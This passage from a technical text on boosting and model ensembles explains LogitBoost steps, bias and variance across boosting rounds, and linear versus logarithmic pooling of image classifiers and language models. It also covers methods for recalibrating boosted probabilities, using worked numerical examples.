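the size of the probability residual divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Because AdaBoost's score is half the logit, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Reading it as an ordinary logit would give 0.73.

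The gradient is known only for training cases, since it requires the outcome. Boosting therefore fits a model to the gradients so that it can predict them for new cases. The rest of the procedure is the same as for numerical targets. Bühlmann and Hothorn's version starts every case at the logit of the base rate and multiplies each model's predictions by a learning rate, often 0.1, before adding them to the logits.

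### The LogitBoost step

The gradient gives a direction but not a good step length. Suppose a leaf, one of the final groups into which a tree sorts cases, contains 100 cases with a current forecast of 0.6, and the event happens in 75 of them. The residuals are 0.4 for 75 cases and −0.6 for 25, with a mean of 0.15. Adding 0.15 to the logit, which is 0.405, raises the forecast only to 0.635. Raising it to the observed frequency of 0.75 would take an increase of 0.693 in the logit.

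Friedman and colleagues use Newton's method, which divides the slope of the loss by its curvature. The log loss has a curvature of q(1 − q) in the logit, here 0.24, so the step is 0.15/0.24 = 0.625 and the new forecast is 0.737. A second step gives 0.7498. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the forecast to only 0.615. Each later round closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so the forecast reaches about 0.70 after ten rounds.

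Their algorithm, LogitBoost, computes for each case a working response and a weight,

z = (y − q)/(q(1 − q)) and q(1 − q),

and fits the next model to z by weighted least squares. In a tree, each leaf's prediction is then the sum of its residuals divided by the sum of its q(1 − q), which is the Newton step. Friedman and colleagues add half of it, because their F is half the logit.

The working response z can become very large. For example, an event that happens after a forecast of 0.01 has z = 100. LogitBoost limits z to a maximum between 2 and 4 to avoid numerical problems. This event has a weight of 0.0099, so it contributes 0.99 to its leaf's sum without the limit and at most 0.04 with it. The limit therefore also makes LogitBoost react to a confident mistake about as weakly as boosting on the Brier score does.

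Without a limit, the Newton step can overshoot. If a leaf has a forecast of 0.01 and 99% of its events happen, the logit should rise by 9.2, but the Newton step raises it by 99. Friedman and colleagues also propose Gentle AdaBoost, which takes Newton steps on the exponential loss. Each step changes the logit by at most 2, and they report that the method often outperforms LogitBoost when stability matters.

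Buja and colleagues extend the LogitBoost step to every smooth proper rule. Exact Newton steps can fail for rules that are not convex in the logit, because some of the weights become negative. Fisher scoring avoids this by computing the curvature as if the current forecasts were the true probabilities. The working response is then the same for every rule, and the weight is w(q)(q(1 − q))². For the log score, this step is the LogitBoost step. The weights depend on the current forecast, not the outcome, so boosting does not need to give extra weight to the cases it got wrong.

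In the leaf of 100 cases, every proper rule gives the same Fisher step, 0.625, because all the cases have the same forecast. The rules give different steps when the forecasts within a leaf differ. Suppose a leaf contains 50 cases with a forecast of 0.5 and 50 with a forecast of 0.01, and the event happens in 25 of the first group and 10 of the second. The step is 0.73 under the log score, 0.03 under the Brier score and 3.2 under the boosting loss.

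### Adding corrections to the probability itself

L2 boosting, named after the squared-error (L2) loss, fits each model to y − q and adds the result directly to the probability. Boosting on the log score fits the same residuals but adds the result to the logit. Since the Brier score is convex in the probability, an event that happens after a forecast of 0.01 keeps its full residual of 0.99.

A single regression tree trained on outcomes of 0 and 1 forecasts the average outcome in each leaf, which always lies between 0 and 1. A sum of trees can fall outside that range. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers and looks at two warning signs. Of the 40 borrowers with neither sign, 10% default. Of the 25 with only the first sign, 80% default, as do 80% of the 25 with only the second. Of the 10 with both, 90% default.

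One-split trees can only add a fixed amount for each sign. The additive forecasts with the lowest Brier score on these borrowers are 0.17 with no sign, 0.68 with one and 1.19 with both. Boosting on the log score with the same trees adds on the logit scale instead, and its forecasts move towards 0.12, 0.77 and 0.99. Like 1.19, the forecast of 0.99 is too high, but it is a valid probability.

Lowering a forecast of 1.19 to 1 always improves the Brier score, because no outcome is above 1. Under the log score, a forecast of 1 has an infinite loss for the one borrower with both signs who repays. When Bühlmann and Hothorn compute a log score for L2 boosting, they keep the forecasts away from 0 and 1, for instance by 0.00001. That borrower's loss is then 11.5 and the group's average loss is 1.15, compared with an average of 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the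 L2-Loss*, propose a variant that truncates the forecasts after every round, so that the next residuals are computed from valid probabilities.

A forecast above 1 also distorts the later rounds. The nine borrowers with both signs who default have residuals of −0.19, which pushes the next model to lower forecasts that were on the correct side. Friedman and colleagues found that squared error worked quite well for classification, but less well than losses that keep falling as the score moves towards the correct class. They attribute the difference to this penalty for being "too correct".

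Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, present an algorithm that gives a guarantee for L2-type boosting while keeping its forecasts between 0 and 1. The forecaster must state each probability before seeing the outcome, and an adversary may choose the sequence. Over T forecasts, the algorithm's average Brier score exceeds that of the best weighted sum of weak models with limited total weight by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. This holds even if the weighted sum falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

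The algorithm keeps the residuals nearly uncorrelated with every weak model and with the forecasts themselves. These are also the conditions for minimum squared error over weighted sums of the weak models. When L2 boosting has converged on its training data, no weak model is correlated with the residuals. Noarov and Roth's forecaster meets the conditions on outcomes it had not yet seen, so it cannot meet them by memorising. In tests on four real data streams, it had the lowest Brier score on two and was close to the best on the others. It maintained one weak model, while the boosting methods in the comparison maintained 100 each.

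### Bias and variance over the rounds

Bühlmann and Yu derive the exact bias and variance of L2 boosting after every round, provided that the model fitted in each round is linear, meaning that its fitted values are fixed weighted sums of the outcomes. One example is a smoothing spline, which draws a smooth curve through the data. If the weights are also symmetric, the data split into separate patterns, and the model reproduces a fixed share s of its input in each pattern.

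Consider one such pattern, with signal μ and noise ε of variance σ². The first round fits s(μ + ε) and leaves (1 − s)(μ + ε) as the residual. The second round fits a share s of that, and so on. After m rounds the residual is (1 − s)^m (μ + ε), so the fit is

[1 − (1 − s)^m] (μ + ε).

The expected fit falls short of the signal by (1 − s)^m μ, which gives

squared bias = μ²(1 − s)^(2m)

variance = σ²[1 − (1 − s)^m]².

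Bühlmann and Yu number the first fit as round 0, so their exponents are higher by one round. The squared bias falls exponentially, and the variance rises towards σ² in ever smaller steps. The table shows this for a pattern with signal 1, noise variance 0.25 and s = 0.1. The risk is the squared bias plus the variance, excluding the noise in new outcomes.

| Round | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
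|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.003 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.042 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.228 |
| 15 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.229 | 0.231 |
| Convergence | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The risk is lowest, at 0.20, when boosting stops at round 15. Stopping ten rounds earlier nearly doubles the risk, while running to convergence raises it by only a quarter. Bühlmann and Yu think the slow growth of the variance partly explains why boosting is so resistant to overfitting. In one of their simulations with a noise variance of 2, the error after 761 rounds was only 1.09.

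Overfitting does more harm when the signal is weak. Stopping at the best round leaves a share σ²/(μ² + σ²) of the data unfitted. When the signal is 0.2 instead of 1, the best round is the first, with a risk of 0.035, while boosting to convergence still gives a risk of 0.25, about seven times as much. Bühlmann and Yu prove that boosting improves on a single fit if μ²/σ² exceeds 1/(1 − s)² − 1 in every pattern where s is below 1. For s = 0.1 the threshold is 0.23, which the strong signal meets with a ratio of 4 and the weak one, at 0.16, does not.

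Because all patterns share one stopping round, early stopping works poorly if their values of s are unrelated to their signals. A smoothing spline has a large s for smooth, broad patterns and a small s for jagged ones, so early stopping works well when the true function is smooth. After 15 rounds, boosting has fitted practically all of a pattern with s = 0.5 and 14% of one with s = 0.01. In ordinary linear regression, s is 1 for patterns the model can represent and 0 for all others, so rounds after the first change nothing.

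For yes/no outcomes, the noise variance is p(1 − p), which differs from case to case but never exceeds 0.25. Bühlmann and Yu show that their main result still holds because of this bound. If the stopping round grows at the right rate with the sample size, the error of L2 boosting with smoothing splines in estimating a smooth probability curve shrinks as fast as any method's can, at least with a single input variable.

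Running boosting to convergence is a bad idea here too, because each fitted forecast then equals its training outcome, 0 or 1. For a case with a true probability of 0.7, the bias is zero but the variance and the noise are each 0.21, so the expected Brier score on a new outcome is 0.42, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5.

These results do not cover trees, which are not linear because their splits depend on the outcomes. Bühlmann and Yu report the same broad behaviour in experiments with nonlinear models, including AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

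### From squared error to the log score

Part of this account carries over exactly to the log score. The log-score central prediction is the forecast whose logit is the mean of the logits over training samples. A boosted logit is a sum of corrections, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the logit of the central prediction after m rounds is the starting logit plus the average correction from each round. Suppose the logit of a case after some round is 0.8 for half of all training samples and 1.4 for the other half. The mean is 1.1, and the central prediction is 0.750. If the next round adds 0.1 on average, the central prediction moves to 0.769, however much the correction varies across samples.

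The variance formula from Gruber and Buettner also applies, since it needs only the distribution of the logits. When their spread is small, the log-score variance is approximately

q(1 − q)/2 × the ordinary variance of the logit.

In the example, this gives 0.0084, and so does the exact formula.

The exponential path of bias and variance has no such proof for the log score. In L2 boosting, each round removes a fixed share s of the residual. On the logit scale, a correction changes the forecast probability q by about q(1 − q) times the size of the correction, and q changes in every round. For a pattern with s = 0.1, a round of plain gradient boosting removes about 2.5% of the residual when the forecasts are near 0.5, and about 0.5% when they are near 0.05. Newton steps roughly restore the 10%. Bühlmann and Hothorn use this kind of linear approximation to estimate the complexity of a boosted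 model, and they describe the L2 results as useful heuristics for the log score.

The analogy with L2 boosting fails for the variance ceiling. L2 boosting converges to the training outcomes, which are finite, but an outcome of 1 lies at infinity on the logit scale.

### Separable data and leftover noise

A training set is separable if some combination of the models gives a positive logit to every event that happened and a negative one to every event that did not. Doubling all the logits then lowers the log loss on every case. Repeated doubling brings the training loss closer to zero without reaching it, so no finite logits give the lowest loss. Friedman and colleagues note that boosting keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after it classifies every training case correctly.

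A leaf containing ten cases, each with a true event probability of 0.9, illustrates the effect on the forecasts. All ten events happen in about 35% of training samples. In those samples, each residual is 1 − q, which is always positive, and the Newton step is 1/q, which never falls below 1. Starting from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast changes as follows.

| Round | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
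|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.902 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.099 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.99998 | 0.100 | 1.07 |

After round 16, the Brier score gets worse by at most 0.01, since the forecast can only move from 0.9 to 1. The log score worsens by about 0.1 every ten rounds, without limit. The error rate doesn't change after the first round because the forecast stays above 0.5.

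Boosting can overfit even when the data are not separable. If every forecast equals the true probability, the residuals y − p still have variance p(1 − p). For p = 0.7, the residuals are 0.3 in 70% of cases and −0.7 in 30%, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.21. A model fitted to these residuals can lower the training loss, because in any finite sample some groups of cases happen to have more events than their probabilities imply, but it cannot improve the forecasts for new cases.

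Trees search for groups of cases with large mean residuals, which can arise by chance. Suppose a tree can choose among 20 separate groups of 25 cases, all correctly forecast at 0.7. The mean residual of a group has a standard deviation of √(0.21/25) = 0.092, and the largest of the 20 in absolute value is typically about 0.19. If that residual is positive, a full Newton step of 0.19/0.21 on the log-odds scale moves the group's forecast from 0.7 to about 0.85. This raises the expected log loss for new cases in the group by nearly 0.08, and their expected Brier score by 0.024. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast moves to 0.72.

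Raising a predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.85 leaves the predicted class unchanged. This helps explain why, as Bühlmann and Hothorn report, boosting overfits much more slowly in its error rate than in its log-likelihood. The probabilities may therefore have stopped improving even if the test-set error rate is still falling.

### Early stopping, shrinkage and subsampling

Until about 2000, researchers debated whether AdaBoost needed a stopping rule. Bühlmann and Hothorn write that boosting algorithms clearly overfit eventually, and they treat the number of rounds as the main setting to tune. The usual method is cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and picks the round with the lowest loss on the rest. Bühlmann and Yu measure this loss by the error rate for classification, but the examples above suggest that the log or Brier score is better for probabilities.

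Cross-validation can choose a stopping round that is nearly as good as the best one. Bühlmann and Yu boosted splines on 330 measurements of ozone in Los Angeles, a numerical outcome. Stopping at the round chosen by cross-validation gave a mean squared error of 17.8, compared with 17.5 for the best round in hindsight. For one-split trees, the errors were 21.3 and 21.0. The hindsight errors are slightly optimistic because the best round was chosen using the same test data.

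Another method estimates the model's complexity and penalises it. Bühlmann and Hothorn boosted a logistic regression on 194 breast cancer patients, with 32 measurements each, to forecast whether the cancer would return. Minimising their criterion gave 465 rounds, with an estimated complexity of only about 9 degrees of freedom, roughly that of a regression with nine coefficients. Many of the rounds repeat small corrections to the same variables. But the estimate is too low because it ignores the search for the best variable in every round.

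Shrinkage means using a small learning rate ν, which replaces s with νs in the linear theory. This does not reduce the lowest risk that a pattern can reach, but it allows boosting to stop closer to it. If s = 0.9, with the same signal and noise as before, one round overfits and has a risk of 0.21, and a second round raises the risk to 0.245. With a learning rate of 0.1, boosting reaches 0.20 at round 17. In one of Bühlmann and Yu's simulations, a spline was so flexible that every additional round made it worse. When they scaled it down to 2% of its size, many rounds of boosting came close to the best result.

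Trees benefit further from a small learning rate because the splits chosen in each round affect the residuals that the next round fits. Buja and colleagues explain that large early steps give the first models too much weight in the sum. Bühlmann and Hothorn report that a rate of about 0.1 predicts at least as well as larger rates in almost all cases, but requires more rounds.

They also link L2 boosting to the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of its coefficients. When L2 boosting adds one variable at a time in very small steps, its successive solutions approximately match the lasso's as the penalty weakens. Early stopping therefore acts much like a limit on the size of the coefficients. On the logit scale, such a limit keeps the forecasts away from 0 and 1 even when the data are separable.

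Subsampling fits each round's model to a random part of the training cases, often half. In the example with 20 groups, the most extreme group has a mean residual of 0.19, and its mean in a random half would vary around 0.19 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Other groups therefore have the most extreme mean in some rounds, so boosting spreads its corrections across groups instead of returning to the same one.

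Boosting does not need random sampling to work, though. Early versions of AdaBoost drew random samples, which suggested that boosting, like bagging, mainly reduces variance. But Friedman and colleagues point out that boosting performs about as well when it weights all the cases instead of sampling them. It also works with one-split trees, for which bagging does very poorly. Subsampling does not remove the leftover noise either. The training outcomes are the same in every round, so the group's mean residual, averaged over many random halves, is still 0.19, and boosting will fit it with enough rounds.

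## Experiments: averaged classifiers and their probability scores

Measuring variance directly takes many training sets, but researchers working on a benchmark usually have only one. They therefore train several copies of a neural network on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. This method wrongly counts the variance between training sets as bias. It also counts any noise as bias, because each test image has one label, which researchers treat as certain.

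### Estimating bias and variance from one training set

In *Ensembles of Classifiers*, the published version of their earlier paper, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) tested a bootstrap correction for estimates of bias. Suppose a researcher draws ten bootstrap samples from the training set, trains a network on each and finds a bias of 0.30 across the ten networks. Bootstrap samples repeat some cases and omit others, so 0.30 is wrong by an unknown factor. To estimate that factor, the researcher draws ten further samples from each bootstrap sample, trains a network on each and computes the bias within each group of ten. If these biases average 0.40, the estimated factor is 0.40/0.30, and dividing 0.30 by it gives a corrected bias of 0.225. The procedure requires 10 + 100 = 110 networks.

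To compare such estimates with true values, Gupta and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into 50 sets of 1,000. Networks trained on different sets share no training images, so their forecasts can be used to measure the actual bias and variance of training on 1,000 images. They then estimated both from one set alone, and repeated the test with 20 sets of 2,500. In both tests, the bootstrap estimates were closer to the true values than the estimates from seeds, but both methods gave too high a bias and too low a variance. Because the bootstrap was more accurate for the bias, they suggest subtracting the corrected bias from the total loss to obtain the variance.

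Nobody can run this check for the full 50,000 images, since only one such set exists. The actual bias exceeded the actual variance by a wider margin with 2,500 images than with 1,000. From this, Gupta and colleagues infer that the bias is probably larger on the full data too, although the full set is 20 times the size of the 2,500-image sets. They also split CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into 20 sets and trained a smaller network. The estimates began to stabilize only with about ten sets, and the bias again appeared to be larger than the variance.

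Their main experiments vary only the seed, because the bootstrap takes a lot of computation and benchmarks fix the training set. The bias estimated this way is exactly the log loss of a logarithmic pool of infinitely many networks trained on that data set with different seeds.

### Linear and logarithmic pools of image classifiers

In the main experiment, Gupta and colleagues pooled up to 30 wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier, and drew 20 ensembles of each size. The networks had 28 layers and were ten times as wide as a basic network. The paper gives the following values for single networks of two larger designs. The corrupted images are test images with artificial damage, and small differences between the sum of the terms and the total are due to rounding.

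| Test images | Layers, width | Log loss | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40, 10 | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28, 20 | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 40, 10 | 1.170 | 0.923 | 0.247 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 28, 20 | 1.044 | 0.848 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40, 10 | 0.971 | 0.717 | 0.254 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28, 20 | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 40, 10 | 2.887 | 2.355 | 0.532 |
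| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28, 20 | 2.529 | 2.166 | 0.364 |

Variance makes up 14% to 29% of the log loss, and a logarithmic pool over seeds can remove at most that share. For the 40-layer network on CIFAR-100, an infinite logarithmic pool would lower the log loss only from 0.971 to 0.717.

The pools of 28-layer networks matched the theory's predictions. The logarithmic pool's bias stayed constant as the ensemble grew, and both pools reduced the variance, the logarithmic pool by slightly more. The linear pool's bias, which the theory allows to rise or fall, fell on both data sets. Because the two variances were close, this gave the linear pool the lower log loss. Results were similar on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on the corrupted images, where the differences between the pools grew with the severity of the corruption. Linear pooling reduced the variance much more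 than the bias, although the bias was the larger term.

The linear pool won because it had a large advantage on a minority of cases. For two networks and two classes, Gupta and colleagues prove that it has the lower log loss exactly when the networks' probabilities for the true class add up to less than 1, so it is better on the cases that the pair gets wrong. With five networks on CIFAR-100, the logarithmic pool had the lower loss on almost 85% of the test images, by about 0.05, while the linear pool was ahead on the other 15% by about 0.42. If these figures are averages, the linear pool's overall advantage is about 0.02 per image.

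A single confident member can cause such a gap. Suppose four networks give the true class a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.0001. The linear pool is 0.72, with a log loss of 0.33, while the logarithmic pool is 0.48, with a loss of 0.74. If the fifth network gives 0.9999, the logarithmic pool has the lower loss, 0.03 against 0.08. One member can raise the logarithmic pool's loss above the linear pool's by any amount, but can lower it below the linear pool's only by a limited amount.

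This explanation uses the true labels, so it cannot be used to predict which pool will do better on new data. Gupta and colleagues leave that question open. Someone with held-out cases can compare the two pools directly.

### Mixing networks of different designs

Networks with different designs can err in different directions, so pooling them may cancel some of their bias. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of three depths (28, 40 and 52 layers). On CIFAR-100, adding networks to a linear pool reduced bias faster when the pool mixed depths than when all its networks had 40 layers. The mixed pools had higher variance, but the bias fell by more than the variance rose. The benefit came from averaging, since a single network of random depth had a slightly higher log loss than a 40-layer one (0.980 against 0.971).

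The evidence for mixing widths is weaker. In the published paper, Gupta and colleagues report much the same pattern for widths of 10, 20 and 30 as for depths. In the earlier version, however, they found that the lower bias did not make up for the higher variance on CIFAR-100, and the mixed pools only matched pools of width-20 networks.

The earlier version also varied training settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. The researchers trained 1,000 networks, divided them into ten groups of 100, and built an ensemble from each group by repeatedly adding the network that most reduced the log loss on held-out images. These ensembles had lower bias and higher variance than ensembles whose networks differed only in their seeds. The estimates come from only two runs with five ensembles each.

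A pool with more diverse members can still have a higher log loss. Wood and colleagues bagged small neural networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and combined them with the logarithmic pool. Networks with 20 hidden units disagreed more than networks with 100, but the larger networks had much lower average bias and variance, and their pool had a lower log loss. For both network sizes, as with bagged regression trees, adding members improved the pool by increasing the diversity term.

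### Log loss and accuracy in a melanoma test

Adding an exchangeable member never raises the expected log loss, but it can lower the accuracy. Mattei and Garreau show this difference on a medical problem, distinguishing melanomas from benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth. They trained a small network on 1,548 images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 221 more for validation and 443 for testing. They created each ensemble member by switching off a different random half of the units in the network's final layers, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

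Averaged over 500 repetitions, the log loss fell steadily as the ensemble grew, both on images that a very large ensemble classifies correctly and on images that it gets wrong. Accuracy had no clear trend over the whole test set because it rose on the first group and fell on the second.

For example, suppose each member gives a melanoma a probability of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance. A single member classifies it correctly half the time. A very large pool averages 0.4 and always misclassifies it, but the pool's log loss is 0.92, lower than a single member's average of 1.06.

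The falling log loss illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because an average over 500 repetitions is close to the expected loss that the theorem describes. The members share one set of trained weights, so the experiment leaves out differences between seeds and training sets.

### Bagged trees and random forests

A decision tree grown until each leaf contains only one class forecasts 0 or 1 for every case, so a single mistake makes its log loss infinite. Averaging the forecasts of many such trees gives intermediate probabilities. The logarithmic pool would not work here, because it is undefined when one tree forecasts 0 and another forecasts 1.

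In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the probabilities from many learning methods and found those of bagged trees well calibrated without any correction. But averaging makes forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 rare, since every tree would have to give that same forecast. A forest can therefore be underconfident about nearly certain cases.

Adding trees to a random forest improves its probability forecasts more reliably than its predicted classes. Mattei and Garreau cite a large study by Probst and Boulesteix (2018) in which the log and Brier scores kept improving with the number of trees, but the error rate sometimes did not.

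How many trees are enough? Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, give a rule for the Brier score that also follows from the variance formula for averaged models. An ensemble of m members achieves a share 1 − 1/m of the possible gain, so 10 members give 90% and 100 give 99%. A user can therefore predict the score of a large ensemble from the scores of one and two members:

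Brier(m) = Brier(1) − 2(1 − 1/m)[Brier(1) − Brier(2)].

If single trees have an average Brier score of 0.20 and two-tree forests average 0.16, a forest of 100 trees should score about 0.121, and no forest of this kind will score below 0.12.

Räisä and Honkela derived the rule for models trained on several synthetic copies of a data set, and bootstrap samples are a simple case of such copies. In their experiments on real data sets, more synthetic copies generally lowered the error, especially for high-variance methods such as fully grown trees. The rule's predictions were accurate when Räisä and Honkela could measure the error accurately.

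### Recalibrating neural ensembles

The average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, but single neural networks are often overconfident, so whether a pool of networks needs correction depends on the relative size of these effects. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T chosen to minimise the loss on held-out cases. A T above 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme, which for a pooled forecast is called extremising.

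*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes three ways to apply temperature scaling to an ensemble. Individual scaling fits a separate temperature T for each member before averaging. Joint scaling also scales the members before averaging, but uses a single T chosen for the whole ensemble. Pool-then-calibrate fits T to the averaged forecast, which never changes its top-ranked class.

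The earlier example of two overconfident forecasters, who say 0.95 or 0.05 on independent 80% signals, shows why the choice matters.

| Method | T | Pool when both signals point to the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.950 | 0.1177 |
| Individual scaling | 2.12 | 0.800 | 0.1312 |
| Joint scaling | 1.06 | 0.941 | 0.1176 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 1.06 | 0.941 | 0.1176 |

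Individual scaling improves each forecaster but makes their pool worse, because it removes the overconfidence that had offset the effect of averaging.

Rahaman and Thiery proposed pool-then-calibrate in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) and stressed that the order of the two steps matters. Wu and Gales also concluded, in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021), that the final prediction needs its own calibration even when the members are calibrated.

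Later studies differ on how much the correction helps. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, found that averaged neural networks were underconfident and that temperature scaling brought their calibration error back into the range of the individual networks. Scaling both the ensembles and the individual networks also removed a weakness in the log and Brier scores of short-range forecasts. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that averaging improved calibration consistently, while temperature scaling after averaging gave inconsistent results. One possible reason is that its networks were so overconfident that averaging alone corrected most of the miscalibration, as in the example, where the best T for the pool is only 1.06.

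Language models seem to need even less correction. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated logarithmic pools of small models that predict text one byte at a time. Their most flexible method, a neural network that could reshape the whole forecast, removed between 0.02% and 0.68% of the estimated reducible loss, the part of the log loss above the noise. The individual models were already close to calibrated, and recalibrating them separately also gained little. A better correction might reduce the loss further, so these gains are only a lower bound on the miscalibration.

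### Several models or one larger model

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one of its members, so a single larger network is the natural alternative. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two for language models, using pairs and triples from several public families and from models they trained themselves. In most groups the members differ only in their seed, but the Qwen pairs combine models of similar size from two generations.

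As models get larger, the gain from pooling shrinks more slowly than the loss that remains, so pooling removes a growing share of the reducible loss. For the Qwen pairs, the gain of the logarithmic pool over the average member falls roughly as N^(−0.118), where N is the number of parameters, and the reducible loss that remains after pooling falls as N^(−0.276). With ten times as many parameters, the gain is about 24% smaller and the remaining loss about 47% smaller. The share removed, unlike the gain, depends on an estimate of the noise in text, so its size is uncertain.

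Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the ensembles with larger single models in two ways. In the first, the single model had as many parameters as all the members together and trained on the same data. In the second, it used the same total training compute as the ensemble, so the model compared with a two-member ensemble had about 1.41 times the parameters of each member and trained on 1.41 times the data. Most ensembles had a higher log loss than the larger model, but the gap generally narrowed with size. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. Some already do on specialised material unlike their training data, such as chess games and music notation, where the members disagree much more.

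Methods that build an ensemble with less compute lose much of the benefit. Copies that share the first half of training and then train on the remaining data in different orders lose about 63% of the gain from fully independent runs. Adding a penalty that encourages disagreement makes the members more diverse but individually worse, and the two effects largely cancel.

### Limits of the experiments

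Gupta and colleagues found that linear pooling lowers the bias and beats logarithmic pooling on three image collections, using one family of networks. The corrupted images are altered copies of the CIFAR test images, so they add little independent evidence, and the researchers ask whether the result holds for other data and tasks. The comparison of log losses is better supported than the explanation based on bias, because they measured the losses directly, while their estimate of the bias also includes noise and the variance between training sets.

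Repeating an experiment with new seeds also does not show how much the result depends on the training set. The linear pool might lose on a different sample of 50,000 images, and 20 draws of each ensemble cannot rule that out. Changing the order of the training data does not solve this problem, because the models still learn from the same data. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' byte-level models, reordering the text increased disagreement by only about 4% compared with changing the starting weights alone.

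Image benchmarks also differ from most forecasting problems in their true probabilities. The true probability that a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat is close to 1, so a good classifier should be nearly certain about most images. For rain or loan defaults, the true probabilities are often far from both 0 and 1, and confident members are more likely to be wrong. The CIFAR results therefore do not show which pool is better for such events.

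## Experiments: the probabilities that boosting produces

Boosted decision trees often classify very well but give poor probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, first published in 2005, found that AdaBoost's forecasts cluster in the middle of the scale, away from 0 and 1. Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007), in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*, found instead that boosting drives its forecasts to 0 and 1. Both were right, and their findings differ because they converted AdaBoost's votes into probabilities in different ways.

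### From votes to probabilities

AdaBoost produces many small models. Each one votes for or against the event, and more accurate models have heavier votes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana took the forecast to be f, the share of the total weight that votes for the event. Mease and colleagues used a formula from Friedman and colleagues, which gives the forecast 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), where the score F is the weight of the votes for the event minus the weight of the votes against it.

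If A is the total weight of all the votes, then F = A(2f − 1), and the formula becomes

1/(1 + e^(−2A(2f − 1))).

Suppose the models that vote for the event hold 60% of the total weight. The vote share gives a forecast of 0.6 whatever the total weight, but the formula gives 0.60 if the total weight is 1, 0.88 if it is 5 and 0.99999 if it is 30. The total weight rises with every round because every model that does better than chance gets a positive weight. The same ensemble can therefore give underconfident forecasts by vote share and overconfident forecasts by the formula.

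The vote shares cluster because AdaBoost concentrates on the cases it gets wrong. Later models therefore learn mainly from hard cases, and their votes on easy cases are far from unanimous. After 1,024 rounds, the shares were underconfident on all eight of Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's test problems, and on seven of them the shares did not approach 0 or 1.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also tried the formula. With full-sized trees, it pushed their forecasts to 0 and 1, so the results of the two studies agree where both use the formula.

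### Recalibrating one-split trees and full trees

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana then compared several ways of correcting the probabilities. They boosted one-split trees for up to 8,192 rounds and full trees for up to 2,048. The table gives the average log loss of the best models over the eight problems. The losses appear to be computed with base-2 logarithms, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 1 instead of 0.693.

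| Forecast | One-split trees | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Friedman and colleagues' formula | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on the log score instead | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| Platt scaling of the vote share | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Isotonic regression on the vote share | 0.466 | 0.381 |

Platt scaling passes the vote share through the curve 1/(1 + e^(af + b)) and chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on held-out cases. The formula gives a curve of the same form, with a = −4A and b = 2A, but its steepness comes from the training votes, while Platt scaling fits the steepness to the held-out outcomes. With a total weight of 30, the formula sets a to −120. If fitting to the held-out cases instead gives a = −10 and b = 5, a share of 0.6 becomes a forecast of 0.73.

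Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher share never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. If four held-out cases, ordered from lowest to highest share, have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, it forecasts 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The method's flexibility makes it overfit small samples, and Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases. Both methods need held-out data. If boosting has separated the training cases perfectly, isotonic regression on those same cases returns only zeros and ones.

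For one-split trees, all the fixes worked about equally well. For full trees, the formula did worse than the raw vote share, and boosting on the log score did slightly worse than that share even with the best number of rounds. The two recalibration methods cut the log loss of full trees by about 21% and their squared error by about 13%. The votes therefore ranked the cases well but were on the wrong scale. After recalibration, boosted full trees gave better probabilities than every other method in the comparison, including bagged trees and neural networks.

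### Accurate classes with poor probabilities

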